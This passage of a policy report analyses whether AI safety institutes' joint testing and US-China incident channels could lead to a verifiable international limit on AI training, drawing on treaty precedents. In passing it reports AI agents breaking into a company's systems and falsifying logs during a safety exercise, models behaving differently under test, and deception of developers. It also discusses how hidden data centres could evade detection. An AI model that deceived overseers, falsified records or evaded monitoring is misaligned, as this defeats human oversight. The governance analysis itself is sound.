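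The Montreal Protocol complicates the comparison, because it grew steadily but had targets, deadlines and trade penalties from the beginning. *New Modes of Pluralist Global Governance* (de Búrca, Keohane and Sabel, 2013) uses it as an example of a gradual approach that relies on regular revision, open participation and monitoring. On that view, a small first step can lead to further cooperation if it comes with a routine for checking results and changing the rules. Advocates of the transformational model wanted a small first step but tended to leave out the penalties.

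Downs says the sequential route works only if the first members gain a good deal by themselves, which may not be true in security, where an agreement that leaves out the difficult states can achieve almost nothing. A limit on AI that omitted either the United States or China would have that problem from the start.

### Nuclear accidents

The closest precedent for an AI incident channel is the treaty that followed Chernobyl. The reactor exploded on 26 April 1986. The Soviet government told other countries nothing until the evening of 28 April, after a nuclear plant in Sweden had detected the fallout. On 26 September, members of the International Atomic Energy Agency adopted the Convention on Early Notification of a Nuclear Accident.

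The drafters could move so fast partly because they worked from voluntary guidelines on what to report, which the agency had published in 1985. This supports Baker's claim that voluntary work shapes later treaties, although the guidelines had not produced a treaty by themselves.

A member must notify other states of an accident that has released, or may release, radioactive material across a border if the release could affect another state's safety. The government of the country where the accident happens judges whether it could. The duty does not cover accidents involving nuclear weapons, although the nuclear powers said they would report those voluntarily.

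Downs gives procedures for nuclear accident notices as an example of an agreement that needs no enforcement, because nobody gains by breaking it alone. That is plausible for the format of a notice but less convincing for the decision to send one, since a government may hope to avoid embarrassment, lawsuits or questions about a military site. In autumn 2017, monitoring stations across Europe detected a cloud of radioactive ruthenium. Scientists later traced it to the southern Urals, where Russia has a large nuclear complex at Mayak. Russia denied that the complex was responsible, and no state has admitted to the release.

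In 1994, the Convention on Nuclear Safety followed the sharing of accident reports, but its rules on preventing accidents are weak. It covers civil nuclear power plants and imposes general duties, without detailed technical standards or penalties. Members write reports on their own plants and answer one another's questions at a meeting every three years. Under the convention, if a plant is unsafe and its owner cannot upgrade it, the government should close it as soon as practically possible, but may take account of the country's energy needs and the economic effects.

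Even the Fukushima accident of 2011 did not lead members to strengthen the convention. Switzerland proposed an amendment that would have required older plants to meet modern standards for preventing long-term contamination. The United States and other countries opposed it, and in 2015 the members adopted a non-binding declaration instead. Reporting an accident costs a government much less than rebuilding its reactors, and thirty years of reporting accidents had not made governments more willing to rebuild.

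### Disease outbreaks

Health ministries have shared outbreak reports for longer than any other agencies discussed here have shared incident reports. Until 2005 the International Health Regulations covered only a few diseases, such as cholera and plague. Members of the World Health Organization (WHO) requested a revision in 1995, and China's slow reporting of SARS, which spread abroad in 2003, made it more urgent. The new rules, adopted in 2005, require a government to notify WHO within 24 hours of finding that an event may be an international emergency. WHO can also act on reports from doctors or the press and ask the government to confirm them.

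The last provision is useful because governments have good reason not to report outbreaks. When South African scientists reported the Omicron variant of COVID-19 in November 2021, many countries banned flights from southern Africa within days. A government also has to detect an outbreak before it can report one. The regulations gave members until 2012 to build the necessary laboratories and surveillance, but by late 2014 only 64 of 196 had told WHO that they had done so.

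After the COVID-19 pandemic, governments negotiated a wider treaty, the Pandemic Agreement, which the World Health Assembly adopted on 20 May 2025. WHO describes it as legally binding, but it cannot yet bind any country. To get it adopted, governments set aside the question of how its main mechanism would work, according to Mediafax's *Șeful OMS cere măsuri urgente după noile focare de virusuri mortale* (2026). They left that question for an annex. Africa Global Village's *WHO Member States agree to extend negotiations* (2026) reports that countries cannot proceed to sign and ratify the agreement until they finish the annex.

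Under the annex, countries would quickly share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens, and in return would receive a fair share of the vaccines, tests and treatments that companies developed from them. The dispute over this exchange goes back to at least 2007, when Indonesia stopped sending bird flu samples to WHO's laboratories because companies could use them to make vaccines that Indonesians could not afford. In 2011 WHO's members agreed on a framework, for pandemic influenza only, under which companies that use the samples sign contracts promising vaccines or other help. The framework is a success for technical cooperation, but it has not made it easy to agree on a similar exchange for pathogens in general.

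Rich countries want to let researchers and companies download genetic sequences anonymously. As Hindustan Times' *No consensus among WHO member states on pathogen Access and Benefit Sharing* explains, nobody could then make the users share what they produced. The African Group has proposed that states or regions keep control of their samples and data. According to UA.News' *Anne-Claire Amprou to be considered for WHO group co-chair post*, a manufacturer would need one agreement with the country or regional hub for access and another with WHO on sharing the benefits.

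In September 2026 negotiators were still discussing what counts as a pathogen with pandemic potential, which laboratories and databases would take part, and to whom an advisory group would report. Ramakrishnan (2026), in *WHO Member States proceed carefully with PABS negotiations*, reported a calm mood and some convergence, but no consensus. The negotiators met again in November but did not finish. They now aim to send the annex to the Assembly in May 2027, two years after the agreement itself, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026).

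The delay counts against the view that governments should agree on easy matters first and leave the hard ones for later. Adopting the rest of the text did not make the hard question easier, and developing countries now have a strong reason to hold out because the annex is their main chance to secure a firm promise of vaccines. But rich countries cannot benefit from the parts they wanted until the annex is finished, so the easy agreement has not let them abandon the hard one.

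### Comparing the cases

Four conditions might explain why some of these efforts led to demanding agreements and others did not. The answers below are judgements, and a reasonable reader could disagree with several of them.

| Case | Was a limit cheap? | Was cheating visible? | Could members tighten the rules? | Did a shock intervene? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European common market | Partly: exporters gained, protected firms lost | Mostly: companies could sue | Yes, through common institutions | No single one |
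| European army | No | Never tested | Never in force | Yes, Korea, but it faded |
| Acid rain | For many countries | Mostly, through shared monitoring | Only by new protocols | Yes, forest damage |
| Ozone layer | Increasingly | Yes, sometimes after years | Yes, by vote, without ratification | Yes, the ozone hole |
| Climate | No | Mostly, for national totals | Kyoto: by ratification; Paris: by new pledges | No single one |
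| Nuclear safety | Notices yes, upgrades no | Large releases yes, poor safety less so | Only by ratification | Yes, Chernobyl and Fukushima |
| Disease outbreaks | No: reporting can cost trade and travel | Usually, but late | Yes: changes to the 2005 rules bind members that do not opt out | Yes, SARS and COVID-19 |

A shock is not enough to produce strict rules. Chernobyl and COVID-19 did far more immediate harm than the ozone hole, yet governments responded to Chernobyl with reporting duties and peer review, and to COVID-19 with a treaty they cannot yet sign. A procedure for tightening rules is not enough either. WHO members have one and still have not agreed on who gets the vaccines.

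The ozone agreement is the only case in which all four conditions were favourable, so it cannot show which of them mattered most. Across the other rows, cost looks the most important. Where a limit was expensive, as with climate and nuclear safety, governments kept meeting and reporting for decades without accepting much more. The US and Chinese governments both regard a limit on AI development as very expensive, so the two and a half years between Vienna and Montreal are a poor guide to how soon an AI agreement could follow from an incident channel.

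## Whether evaluation access and incident reports can verify a limit

Suppose the United States and China agreed that neither would let anyone train a model with more than 10^24 operations, the limit in the treaty drafted at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. Each government would want to know where the other's AI chips were and what they were being used for. It would also worry about undeclared data centres, and about research that gets better results from the same amount of computing, since that would gradually weaken the limit.

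Model tests and incident reports supply little of this.

| What a government needs to know | What a model test reveals | What an incident report reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Where the declared data centres are and how many chips they hold | Nothing | At most, that a site where something went wrong exists |
| What those chips are doing | What one finished model can do, which hints at how its developer trained it | That a certain system was running when it failed |
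| Whether there are undeclared data centres | Nothing directly, though a surprisingly strong model raises the question | Something, if a hidden project has an accident and its government admits it |
| Whether researchers are finding ways round the need for computing | An unexplained improvement may be a sign | Very little |

A test covers only the model a company submits. If an American institute tests a Chinese model and finds nothing alarming, it still does not know whether the company has a stronger model it hasn't submitted. Incident reports have a similar gap, because a forbidden training run that goes smoothly produces no incident to report.

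### Declared data centres

*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) assumes that the cheater is a government with plenty of money and skill. The simplest way to check its declared sites is to send inspectors, who count the chips and install cameras to make sure none leave. Alternatively, servers around the world could exchange signals with the chips and use the delay to estimate how far away each one is. This would spare the host country a visit, but the chips would probably need better protection against tampering, whereas inspections could begin immediately.

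Checking what the chips do is harder. A company could log each chip's work, and inspectors could re-run a sample to see whether the results match. The inspectors would then have to show that the hours they could not check were too few for a forbidden training run.

This requirement is strict. If an H100, an Nvidia chip that researchers use as a unit of computing power, does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, a run of 10^24 operations takes about 700,000 chip-hours. A data centre with 20,000 of these chips has 14.4 million chip-hours in a 30-day month, so inspectors would have to account for more than 95 per cent of them. If a cheat could spread the run over a year, they would have to account for about 99.6 per cent.

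Re-running the work also requires a data centre that both governments trust not to leak the code, which Scher and Thiergart think would be difficult to set up. They see more promise in limiting the connections between groups of chips, so that each group can run a model that answers users' questions but the groups cannot efficiently train a large model together. Inspectors could check this without seeing any code. Another option is a secure processor beside each chip that records or restricts what the chip does. Scher and Thiergart think engineers could design and test one version in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips.

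Most of the verification methods examined need years of research before they can be used. Until then, governments can often make up for immature technology by granting more access, for example by letting inspectors into a building because the chips inside do not yet have reliable built-in verification. But inspectors may also learn how the company protects the building, so a government that agrees to a limit early gives up some secrecy.

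Technical cooperation can help by improving verification methods, which would make a limit less intrusive. Scher and Thiergart suggest that such methods could also spur agreements. The nuclear test ban is a reason for caution, since seismologists could monitor underground tests effectively decades before governments banned them.

### Undeclared data centres

In *How to Catch a GPU*, Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) split the policing of a hardware limit into three tasks: keeping monitored sites within the rules, bringing newly made chips under monitoring, and finding chips that nobody has declared. They think the first two are technically feasible. As a last resort, inspectors who lost confidence in a monitored site could have its power cut off. New chips are fairly easy to follow because one Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes almost all the most advanced ones, using machines that only the Dutch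 company ASML supplies.

Hidden chips are harder to find at smaller sites. By one estimate, outsiders relying mainly on satellite images can still find most data centres that have the computing power of 10,000 H100s and draw about 10 megawatts. Smaller ones look more and more like ordinary commercial buildings. In one exercise cited by the same source, a program that searched satellite images recognised every data centre in its sample above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that size.

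The figure of 10,000 is uncertain because it comes from a single analysis of public information and assumes that owners are not trying to hide their sites. Intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites, but Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out that a government could deliberately hide sites of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents. They think the upper end of that range would be difficult to hide.

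Sales records provide another check. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of the rest, leaving perhaps a million unaccounted for. But ownership does not establish a chip's location, and Epoch has located the data centres for only 15 per cent of the total.

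Whether this is good enough depends on how high the cap is. Under the assumption about H100s above, 10,000 of them would reach 10^24 operations in about three days and 10^25 in a month, but would need about eight years to reach 10^27. Proposed agreements have set the cap at all three levels. A search that finds most sites of this size would therefore protect the highest cap fairly well and the lowest very little. But the highest cap permits much more powerful models, and governments would probably have to lower any cap over time as developers learned to do more with less computing. Smaller hidden sites, which are harder to find, would then matter.

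### Research

A cap on computing does not stop people from thinking of better ways to use it. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) examines how governments could check a ban on such research. Developers tested about half of the new techniques behind Meta's Llama 3 and China's DeepSeek-V3 with the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips. Scher knows of no method that could reliably find every cluster of that size in the world. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large models, and testing them at scale takes far more chips. Monitoring large data centres would therefore also slow down research.

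Inspectors could monitor researchers as well as machines. Scher estimates that perhaps tens of thousands of researchers have the skills to advance the most capable models, few enough for governments to interview many of them and offer rewards and protection to whistleblowers. Interviews and whistleblowing become less useful as AI systems take over the research, because a secret project would employ fewer people who might talk.

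Scher lists 28 measures that could help verify a limit. For secret projects, whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work look most effective. For known companies, the best options are automated checks of their code and of what their AI models are working on. Much of this has precedent. For example, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission has kept resident inspectors at every American nuclear power plant since 1978. But precedents can be misleading. Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention may demand a short-notice inspection of any site in another member state, but none has ever done so.

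The 28 measures include testing models for unexplained improvements, which Scher places eleventh of the twelve measures for known companies. They do not include reports of AI accidents.

### Model tests as an alarm

Testing might still help inspectors decide where to look. Suppose a Chinese company declares a training run just below the cap, and its model does far better than others trained with that much computing. The company may have found a better method or better data, or it may have used chips it did not declare. A test cannot distinguish between these explanations, and researchers are still poor at predicting a model's abilities from the inputs to its training. Models may also behave differently when tested. Scher concludes that a test result can justify further investigation but cannot prove a violation.

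Testers also need to know that they are testing the same model the company offers to users. Scher and Thiergart suggest that a trusted execution environment could confirm this. It is a protected part of a chip that runs only code both sides have approved and hides each side's data from the other. Existing chips may not be secure enough to withstand attacks by a determined government.

Model tests would matter more if governments limited what a model can do instead of how much computing its developer may use. A model that reached a forbidden score would clearly have broken the limit, but a low score would not prove compliance, because researchers have no dependable way to establish the most a model can do. Governments would still need to find models that nobody had submitted for testing.

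Verifying a limit this way requires giving testers a legal right to test. Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, studied the EU and nineteen countries, excluding the United States and China. Outside the EU, they found no binding duty on developers of general-purpose models to have them evaluated, and almost none of the bodies that evaluate models had power to act on the results. A company can often decline to answer an institute's questions.

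### What rivals can safely work on together

An American official might accept that joint research would help and still refuse it because of what China could gain. Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues (2025) consider four such risks in *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* Joint research might make AI more powerful everywhere, or help the rival in particular to catch up. It might also expose secrets about something other than AI, such as weaknesses in the power grid, or give the rival an opening for sabotage.

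They then compare four areas of research.

| Area | Main risks | Overall judgement |
|---|---|---|
| Ways to verify claims about AI systems | Inspectors may learn about chips and site security; a rival may hide a flaw in a shared tool | Less challenging |
| Common protocols and good practice | A state may shape standards to favour its own companies | Less challenging |
| Shared software and computing | Either side could use them to build stronger AI, or tamper with them | More challenging |
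| Methods for evaluating models | Some methods improve a rival's models or reveal national secrets | More challenging |

Evaluations are sensitive mainly when they concern dangerous abilities. To find out how much harm a model could do, testers need techniques that draw out its best performance, and its developer can use the same techniques to improve it. Telling a model to "think step by step", for instance, greatly raised scores on many tasks, and some developers now build the instruction into their systems. A developer who wanted a model to have a weapons-related skill could also use a numerical score for that skill as a target. A test of cyberattacks might show which attacks a government fears. Two governments could share tests for bias or false statements with much less risk.

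Bucknall and colleagues compare risks but do not measure benefits, so their ranking is not a list of priorities. It does suggest that Washington and Beijing, as rivals, will find tests of the most dangerous abilities among the hardest things to share in their current talks, and methods for verifying a limit among the easier ones. A limit depends much more on the verification methods than on the tests.

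Governments can also restrict what a verifier learns. Under the Open Skies Treaty, members flew over one another's territory with certified sensors of an agreed resolution, which limited what observers could see to about what the treaty intended. A device could apply the same idea by confirming only how much computing a data centre had used. Both governments would need to be sure that neither had built a secret weakness into it. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing such tools openly and paying outsiders to find flaws.

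### What counts as an incident

Common definitions of an AI incident are among the protocols classed as less challenging, but agreeing on one is difficult for other reasons. Experts at a 36-person meeting in London in December 2025 disagreed about whether near misses count, whether deliberate misuse of a working system counts, and whether an incident has to be a single event, according to The Future Society's *Serious AI Incident Prevention & Preparedness*.

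Lawmakers have answered these questions in different ways. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) describes the EU and Californian rules and the definition New York borrowed from California. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) gives New York's deadline. China's nearest equivalent is a set of cybersecurity rules in force since November 2025.

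| | What triggers a report | Deadline | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU | Death or serious harm to health, property or the environment; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breaches of fundamental rights law | 2 to 15 days for high-risk systems, depending on the harm | National authorities, or the EU AI Office for the most powerful general-purpose models |
| California | Death or injury after a developer loses control of a model or someone steals or alters its weights; harm from a catastrophic risk; some cases of a model deceiving its developer | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | The state's emergency services office, or another suitable authority in urgent cases |
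| New York, from January 2027 | As in California | 72 hours | State authorities |
| China | Serious cybersecurity incidents, with or without AI | 4 hours for most network operators, 1 hour for critical infrastructure | Government authorities |

The EU has postponed its main rules for high-risk systems until December 2027 at the earliest, so for now its duties on the developers of general-purpose models matter more. China's reporting deadlines are the shortest, but they apply mostly to whoever runs the affected network. If an AI agent shut down a hospital's computers, the hospital would have to report it. These rules do not clearly cover a laboratory that finds its model has been deceiving it. Separate Chinese rules from 2023 require generative AI providers to report illegal content, which is a different problem.

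Except in its clause on deception, California's definition of a reportable incident requires actual harm, as does most of the EU's. This can exclude serious incidents. In the Hugging Face intrusion, hundreds of agents broke into another company's systems and falsified logs, but apparently injured nobody. Under California's definition, a duty to report it would probably depend on the deception clause, which applies only if the deception clearly increases the risk of a catastrophe and excludes tests designed to provoke such behaviour. Because the agents were taking part in a safety exercise, lawyers could argue for or against a duty to report.

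In *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026) tried to improve how incidents are filtered by drawing up eight criteria for deciding whether one needs an international response. They applied the criteria to ten cases. Five qualified, two called for a lesser alert, and three were rejected. The criteria include whether the harm is spreading across borders, whether it can be reversed, and whether a near miss has exposed a weakness that other systems share.

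One criterion calls for immediate escalation, before anyone has been hurt, if a model helps someone with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, someone steals a model's weights, or the developer loses control. Gomez and colleagues took the idea from the International Health Regulations, under which a single case of smallpox requires a report. They argue that waiting for harm makes little sense when there is little time to act and the damage may be permanent. A company can detect the theft of its model but may never learn how the thief uses it.

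They also criticise rules that judge every incident separately. If agents at five companies each escape a test network and do minor damage, no single escape may be worth reporting on its own. Governments might therefore never receive much of the evidence that could convince them of a common fault.

Ten cases are too few to show how well the criteria would work, and Gomez and colleagues accept that other assessors might have classified some of them differently. Their framework also excludes military AI, as existing rules do, so a case about software that selects military targets did not qualify. A limit between rivals could hardly exclude military AI, because secret military projects are among the things each side would most want to know about.

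### Whether governments receive the facts

The company involved is usually the first to decide whether an event meets the legal definition. Gomez and colleagues point out that developers see most of the early signs and have the least incentive to report them, which they see as an argument for compulsory reporting. Even a company willing to report may miss incidents. Sidhu and colleagues cite research on cloud services for generative AI in which people, rather than automatic monitors, reported 38.3 per cent of the incidents. According to The Future Society, AI incidents become known mainly through journalism, social media and lawsuits.

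Under the Californian and New York laws, companies report to state officials, but the federal government deals with Beijing. Passing the reports from state to federal officials adds another step at which they can stall or lose their useful parts.

Many other countries have no such system. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) found that in May 2026 very few jurisdictions required reports of AI incidents specifically. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), a study led by researchers in Beijing and Cambridge, examined public information on 24 countries and found that fewer than 30 per cent had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses.

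Even complete incident reporting would do little to verify a limit on training, because none of the eight criteria that Gomez and colleagues propose would flag a company that trained a forbidden model without an incident.

### What a binding agreement could reuse

The system for sending notices would be the easiest part to reuse, and it could also carry the advance notices of training runs that Baker suggests. Activity, rather than harm, would have to trigger a report, and domestic law would have to compel companies to report.

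A treaty could adopt, almost unchanged, a short list of events that always require a report, such as the theft of a powerful model's weights. It could do the same with arrangements for secure testing, including the rules for entering a company's premises and ways to confirm which model is on the machine. Common tests could also help governments decide when to lower a cap on model size. If the tests showed that models of a given size had become more capable, the old cap would no longer prevent the same dangers.

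The tools for detecting violations of a limit would mostly have to be new. They include a register of chips, inspectors with a right of entry, equipment for checking what the chips do, and ways to find hidden sites and forbidden research. Exchanging incident reports gives officials little practice at any of these. A supervised test at a company's own data centre is somewhat better preparation, because it accustoms the company to outsiders and shows which secrets need protecting, but the testers would examine only one model, not what the other chips in the building are doing.

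Some of this work has to start well before an agreement. Scher and Thiergart list the secure processors, the mutually trusted data centres and the tracking of existing chips among the urgent tasks. Many of these tools would also help a government regulate its own companies, so the United States or China could start building them without the other's consent.

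## What has followed from AI cooperation since 2023

If small steps lead to binding agreements, cooperation on AI should have become more demanding since governments held their first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023. Signs of this could include more states joining, testers gaining deeper access to models, and governments turning voluntary promises into duties or beginning to settle one of the core questions. Three years is a short time in which to look for these changes, and the last few months are also hard to interpret. AI agents broke into several organisations' computers in the summer of 2026, and the alarm that followed could explain much of what governments did next.

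### The British and American institutes

Britain and the United States both announced AI safety institutes at the time of the Bletchley summit, and in April 2024 they signed the memorandum that Belfield quotes. The memorandum planned a test on a public model, but by the end of the year the two institutes had gone further and jointly tested a new version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. In 2025 OpenAI let British testers use versions of its models that it had not trained to refuse harmful requests, and let them switch off some of its other safeguards. American testers found flaws in ChatGPT Agent that could have let an attacker take over a user's session.

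Companies became used to outside testers, found them useful, and let them see more, which fits the optimists' prediction better than anything else that has happened since Bletchley. But the access still depended on the companies' consent, and in September 2026 it turned out to depend on the American government's too.

That month, the Trump administration asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give the British institute new models until American authorities had reviewed them, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* reports that Anthropic then stopped British officials from examining Claude Mythos 5.1. The administration reversed the policy in October, after lobbying by Britain's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before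 Release, Reversing Trump Policy* reports that he is confident the institute will test the latest models, but says a country that relies on someone else's technology must be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

After almost three years of cooperation between close allies, Britain therefore still had no right to test anything. The cooperation did give British ministers an institute they were willing to fight for, a modest example of the support for common work that Haas expected to grow.

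The American institute has become weaker. In June 2025 the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, dropping the word "safety". Investing News Network's *Trump Admin Strips "Safety" from AI Oversight Institute in Move to Rebrand* says its new tasks included looking for hidden vulnerabilities in foreign AI systems and opposing what the administration saw as excessive regulation abroad. Testing also became part of the competition between the United States and China. A few months after the renaming, the centre published tests of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek and reported that they were less capable than the best American models and easier to hijack. Anyone can download these models, so the centre did not need China's permission to test them.

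In 2026 the administration renamed the centre again, this time using Trump's preferred term, "super intelligence". Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) describes a small office with no permanent leader that has stopped publishing its research. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of the British institute's. Two former officials told the Associated Press that the administration had recently asked the centre's officials to report informally to the White House. CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* says that the White House finalised a voluntary framework in August but did not release it, so the terms on which American companies now submit models for testing are not public.

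Among these bodies, only the EU's AI Office can insist on access.

| Body | Access to models in late 2026 | What the access depends on |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | Leading American models before release | The companies' consent and Washington's |
| US centre | Models that companies agree to submit | Voluntary arrangements, partly unpublished |
| EU AI Office | General-purpose models on the EU market, on demand | The AI Act |

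The European Commission, which includes the AI Office, has been able to enforce this power with fines since August 2026. But European negotiators agreed on the AI Act in December 2023, before the institutes had tested anything together, so joint testing can't have led to the Act.

### The network and its joint tests

In November 2024 the British and American institutes formed an international network with counterparts from Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore and South Korea. In *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*, Finlay (2026) counts the network among the most tangible innovations from the AI summits. Its members have published three joint exercises.

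In their first joint test, in 2024, the institutes assessed a Meta model's general knowledge, its tendency to make up answers and its command of several languages. They found that small differences in test setup could change the score.

*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) covers the second exercise, which examined how well two models refused harmful requests in ten languages. It reports that the safeguards held up better in some languages than in others. The reliability of automatic scoring also varied, so testers still needed human reviewers. *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025), from Australia's Department of Industry, names Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom as the leaders.

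The third exercise tested AI agents. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes about 160 tasks involving fraud or leaks of sensitive information, which the institutes translated from English into eight other languages. Two models acted as agents, and two other models and human reviewers judged their actions. In one kind of task, a user asks the agent to post some tweets from a file, and one of the tweets contains a password. The agent fails if it posts the password or refuses to post anything, and passes if it leaves out the password or checks with the user first. A separate part of the exercise, led by the British institute, tested agents' hacking skills.

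Two governments that want to compare results have to agree on details like these, and the institutes are getting better at it. After the second exercise, they added another AI judge and asked reviewers to record more about each answer. Optimists expect shared methods like this to make a limit easier to write. But Seah and colleagues say that test results were not the main aim, and do not name the models. The institutes were working out how to test agents, and did not try to decide how dangerous a model would have to be before governments should stop its development.

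Some members also have much more control over the tests than others. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) compared the documented roles of all ten members in the three exercises. The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. Kenya's institute progressed from annotating data to designing tasks, and wrote ten of the fraud tasks in the third exercise, but Adan and colleagues found no record that it had run a model. The EU AI Office, by contrast, ran tests that others had designed.

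It is unclear whether Kenya could have repeated the tests alone. Under any treaty that used such tests, a country that could not run them itself would have to rely on another government's results.

The United States helped lead the first exercise but does not appear among the participants in the second or third. It remained in the network, and Australia's Department of Industry lists it among the attendees at a directors' meeting in July 2025. That December, the members dropped "safety" from the network's name, making it the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK government's press release, *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*, presents the change as a commitment to the science of testing, with Britain as coordinator. The narrower purpose may have made it easier for the United States to stay. The release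 lists the same ten members that founded the network, which do not include China.

No member appears to have accepted an international obligation because of a joint test. The Council of Europe's AI convention is binding, but its negotiators began work in 2022, before any of the institutes existed.

At the second AI summit, in Seoul in May 2024, 27 countries and the EU promised to work on shared thresholds above which an AI model's risks would be severe, and to have proposals ready for the next summit. This was the closest governments came to the core question of where to set a limit, since agreed thresholds could have been a first step towards answering it. The next summit, in Paris in February 2025, ended with a declaration that set no thresholds. China signed it, although it had not joined the Seoul promise, while the United States and Britain refused.

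### Reporting through the OECD and the G7

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies, has tried to make reports of AI incidents comparable. In November 2023 it launched a public monitor that collects incidents from news stories. In May 2024 it published definitions that separate an incident, in which an AI system causes harm, from a hazard, which could plausibly lead to one. In February 2025 it published a common reporting format with 29 criteria, seven of them mandatory for anyone who uses it.

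This resembles the growth that optimists expect when an institution has its own staff. The OECD began by collecting reports and went on to propose a common vocabulary and a common form. But it did not ask more of governments over time. Governments have no duty to send it reports, and a monitor that relies on journalists will miss accidents that companies keep quiet. The World Internet Conference, in its survey of 24 countries, still found particularly clear gaps in cross-border exchange of risk information and in joint exercises.

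The G7, a group of seven large democracies, has focused on what companies report about their own safety work. In October 2023 it agreed on a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. In February 2025 the OECD opened a framework under which developers publish answers about how they identify risks, protect their models and handle incidents. Thirteen large companies, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, had already pledged to take part. By September 2025, when the OECD published an analysis of the answers, 20 organisations had submitted reports, none of them a Chinese developer.

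The framework is somewhat stronger than the code alone, because critics can check the answers that companies publish. But the OECD does not verify the answers, and companies can decline to take part. The number of governments involved has grown faster than the number of companies. In May 2024, 49 countries and regions joined a group that supports the G7's work, though membership required little of them.

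The UN has the widest membership of all. Its scientific panel on AI, with 40 researchers from different regions, released its first assessment on 1 July 2026, shortly before the first UN Global Dialogue on AI in Geneva. Finlay wants the panel to work with the network of institutes on what to measure and how. This could help create the community of experts that Peter Haas described, and it would include Chinese scientists, unlike the network. Neither the panel nor the dialogue can impose duties on governments.

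### Talks between Washington and Beijing

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024, six months after Biden and Xi agreed to them in California. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions. The two sides issued no joint statement and held no second meeting before Biden left office. In November 2024, Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons.

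The next published agreement came in September 2026, under a different American president. It created the dialogue and the incident channel.

| Date | What the two sides agreed | How they recorded it |
|---|---|---|
| May 2024 | Nothing specific, after one meeting | Separate accounts |
| November 2024 | Humans control the decision to use nuclear weapons | Both governments' written accounts |
| September 2026 | A dialogue on AI and a channel for incidents | Both governments' written accounts |
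| November 2026 | Humans take part in major military decisions that use AI | Spoken remarks by American officials |

Bessent predicted in a speech on 10 November 2026 that the United States and China would exchange testing methods, as The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reported. This would go beyond the September announcement, which mentioned only an exchange of views on risks and benefits. He wanted the dialogue to prevent misunderstanding, and warned that the two countries' interests would not always coincide.

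Six days later the US Commerce Department tightened its controls on advanced chips. The new rules also cover chips in overseas data centres, where Chinese companies can rent computing power, according to a Reuters report in The Straits Times. China's foreign and commerce ministries objected, according to Global Times (2026). Analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) saw the restrictions as one of several threats to the recent improvement in relations.

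The chip rules restrict Chinese AI development far more directly than anything the two governments have agreed on. They are also enforceable under American law, while the dialogue is voluntary. The US government could offer to relax them in return for a limit that both countries accept, similar to Baker's proposed exchange of access for restraint, but there is no sign that it has done so.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The next day Bessent announced their understanding on military decisions, but VOA notes that the written statements did not include it. Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus* says the Chinese foreign ministry's account mentioned keeping AI under human control but not limits on military systems. It also asks whether an officer could approve a whole operation or would have to confirm every strike. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans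 in charge of military AI* says neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

The understanding covers many more decisions than the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons, but it is a weaker commitment because only one side has described it and nobody has published the text. It concerns how armies use AI, so it does not bring the two countries closer to limiting AI development.

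Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*, quotes Trump telling Fox News after the summit that he and Xi both wanted "moderate regulations for safety purposes" and would work on them together. He also rejected rules that would "destroy trillions of dollars of value". This position is softer than his opposition to global regulation suggests, and he might not consider an agreement between two countries global. He did not say what the regulations would cover.

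It is unclear whether the new dialogue has met. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (ChinaTechNews.com, 2026) quotes the White House as promising the next exchange "by November 2026" and the Chinese government as promising it "in November 2026". Bessent had said that the Shenzhen meeting would advance the dialogue, so the governments may count the leaders' own conversation as the exchange. By early December there seemed to be no public report of a separate session or of a working incident channel.

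Both militaries had been more open about their talks. Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026) reports on a three-day meeting about safety at sea, held in the week of the Shenzhen summit. It also mentions crisis communication talks in Washington earlier that month, which it describes as the fourth of their kind. The lack of public information about AI talks is weak evidence that officials had not yet held a similar meeting on AI.

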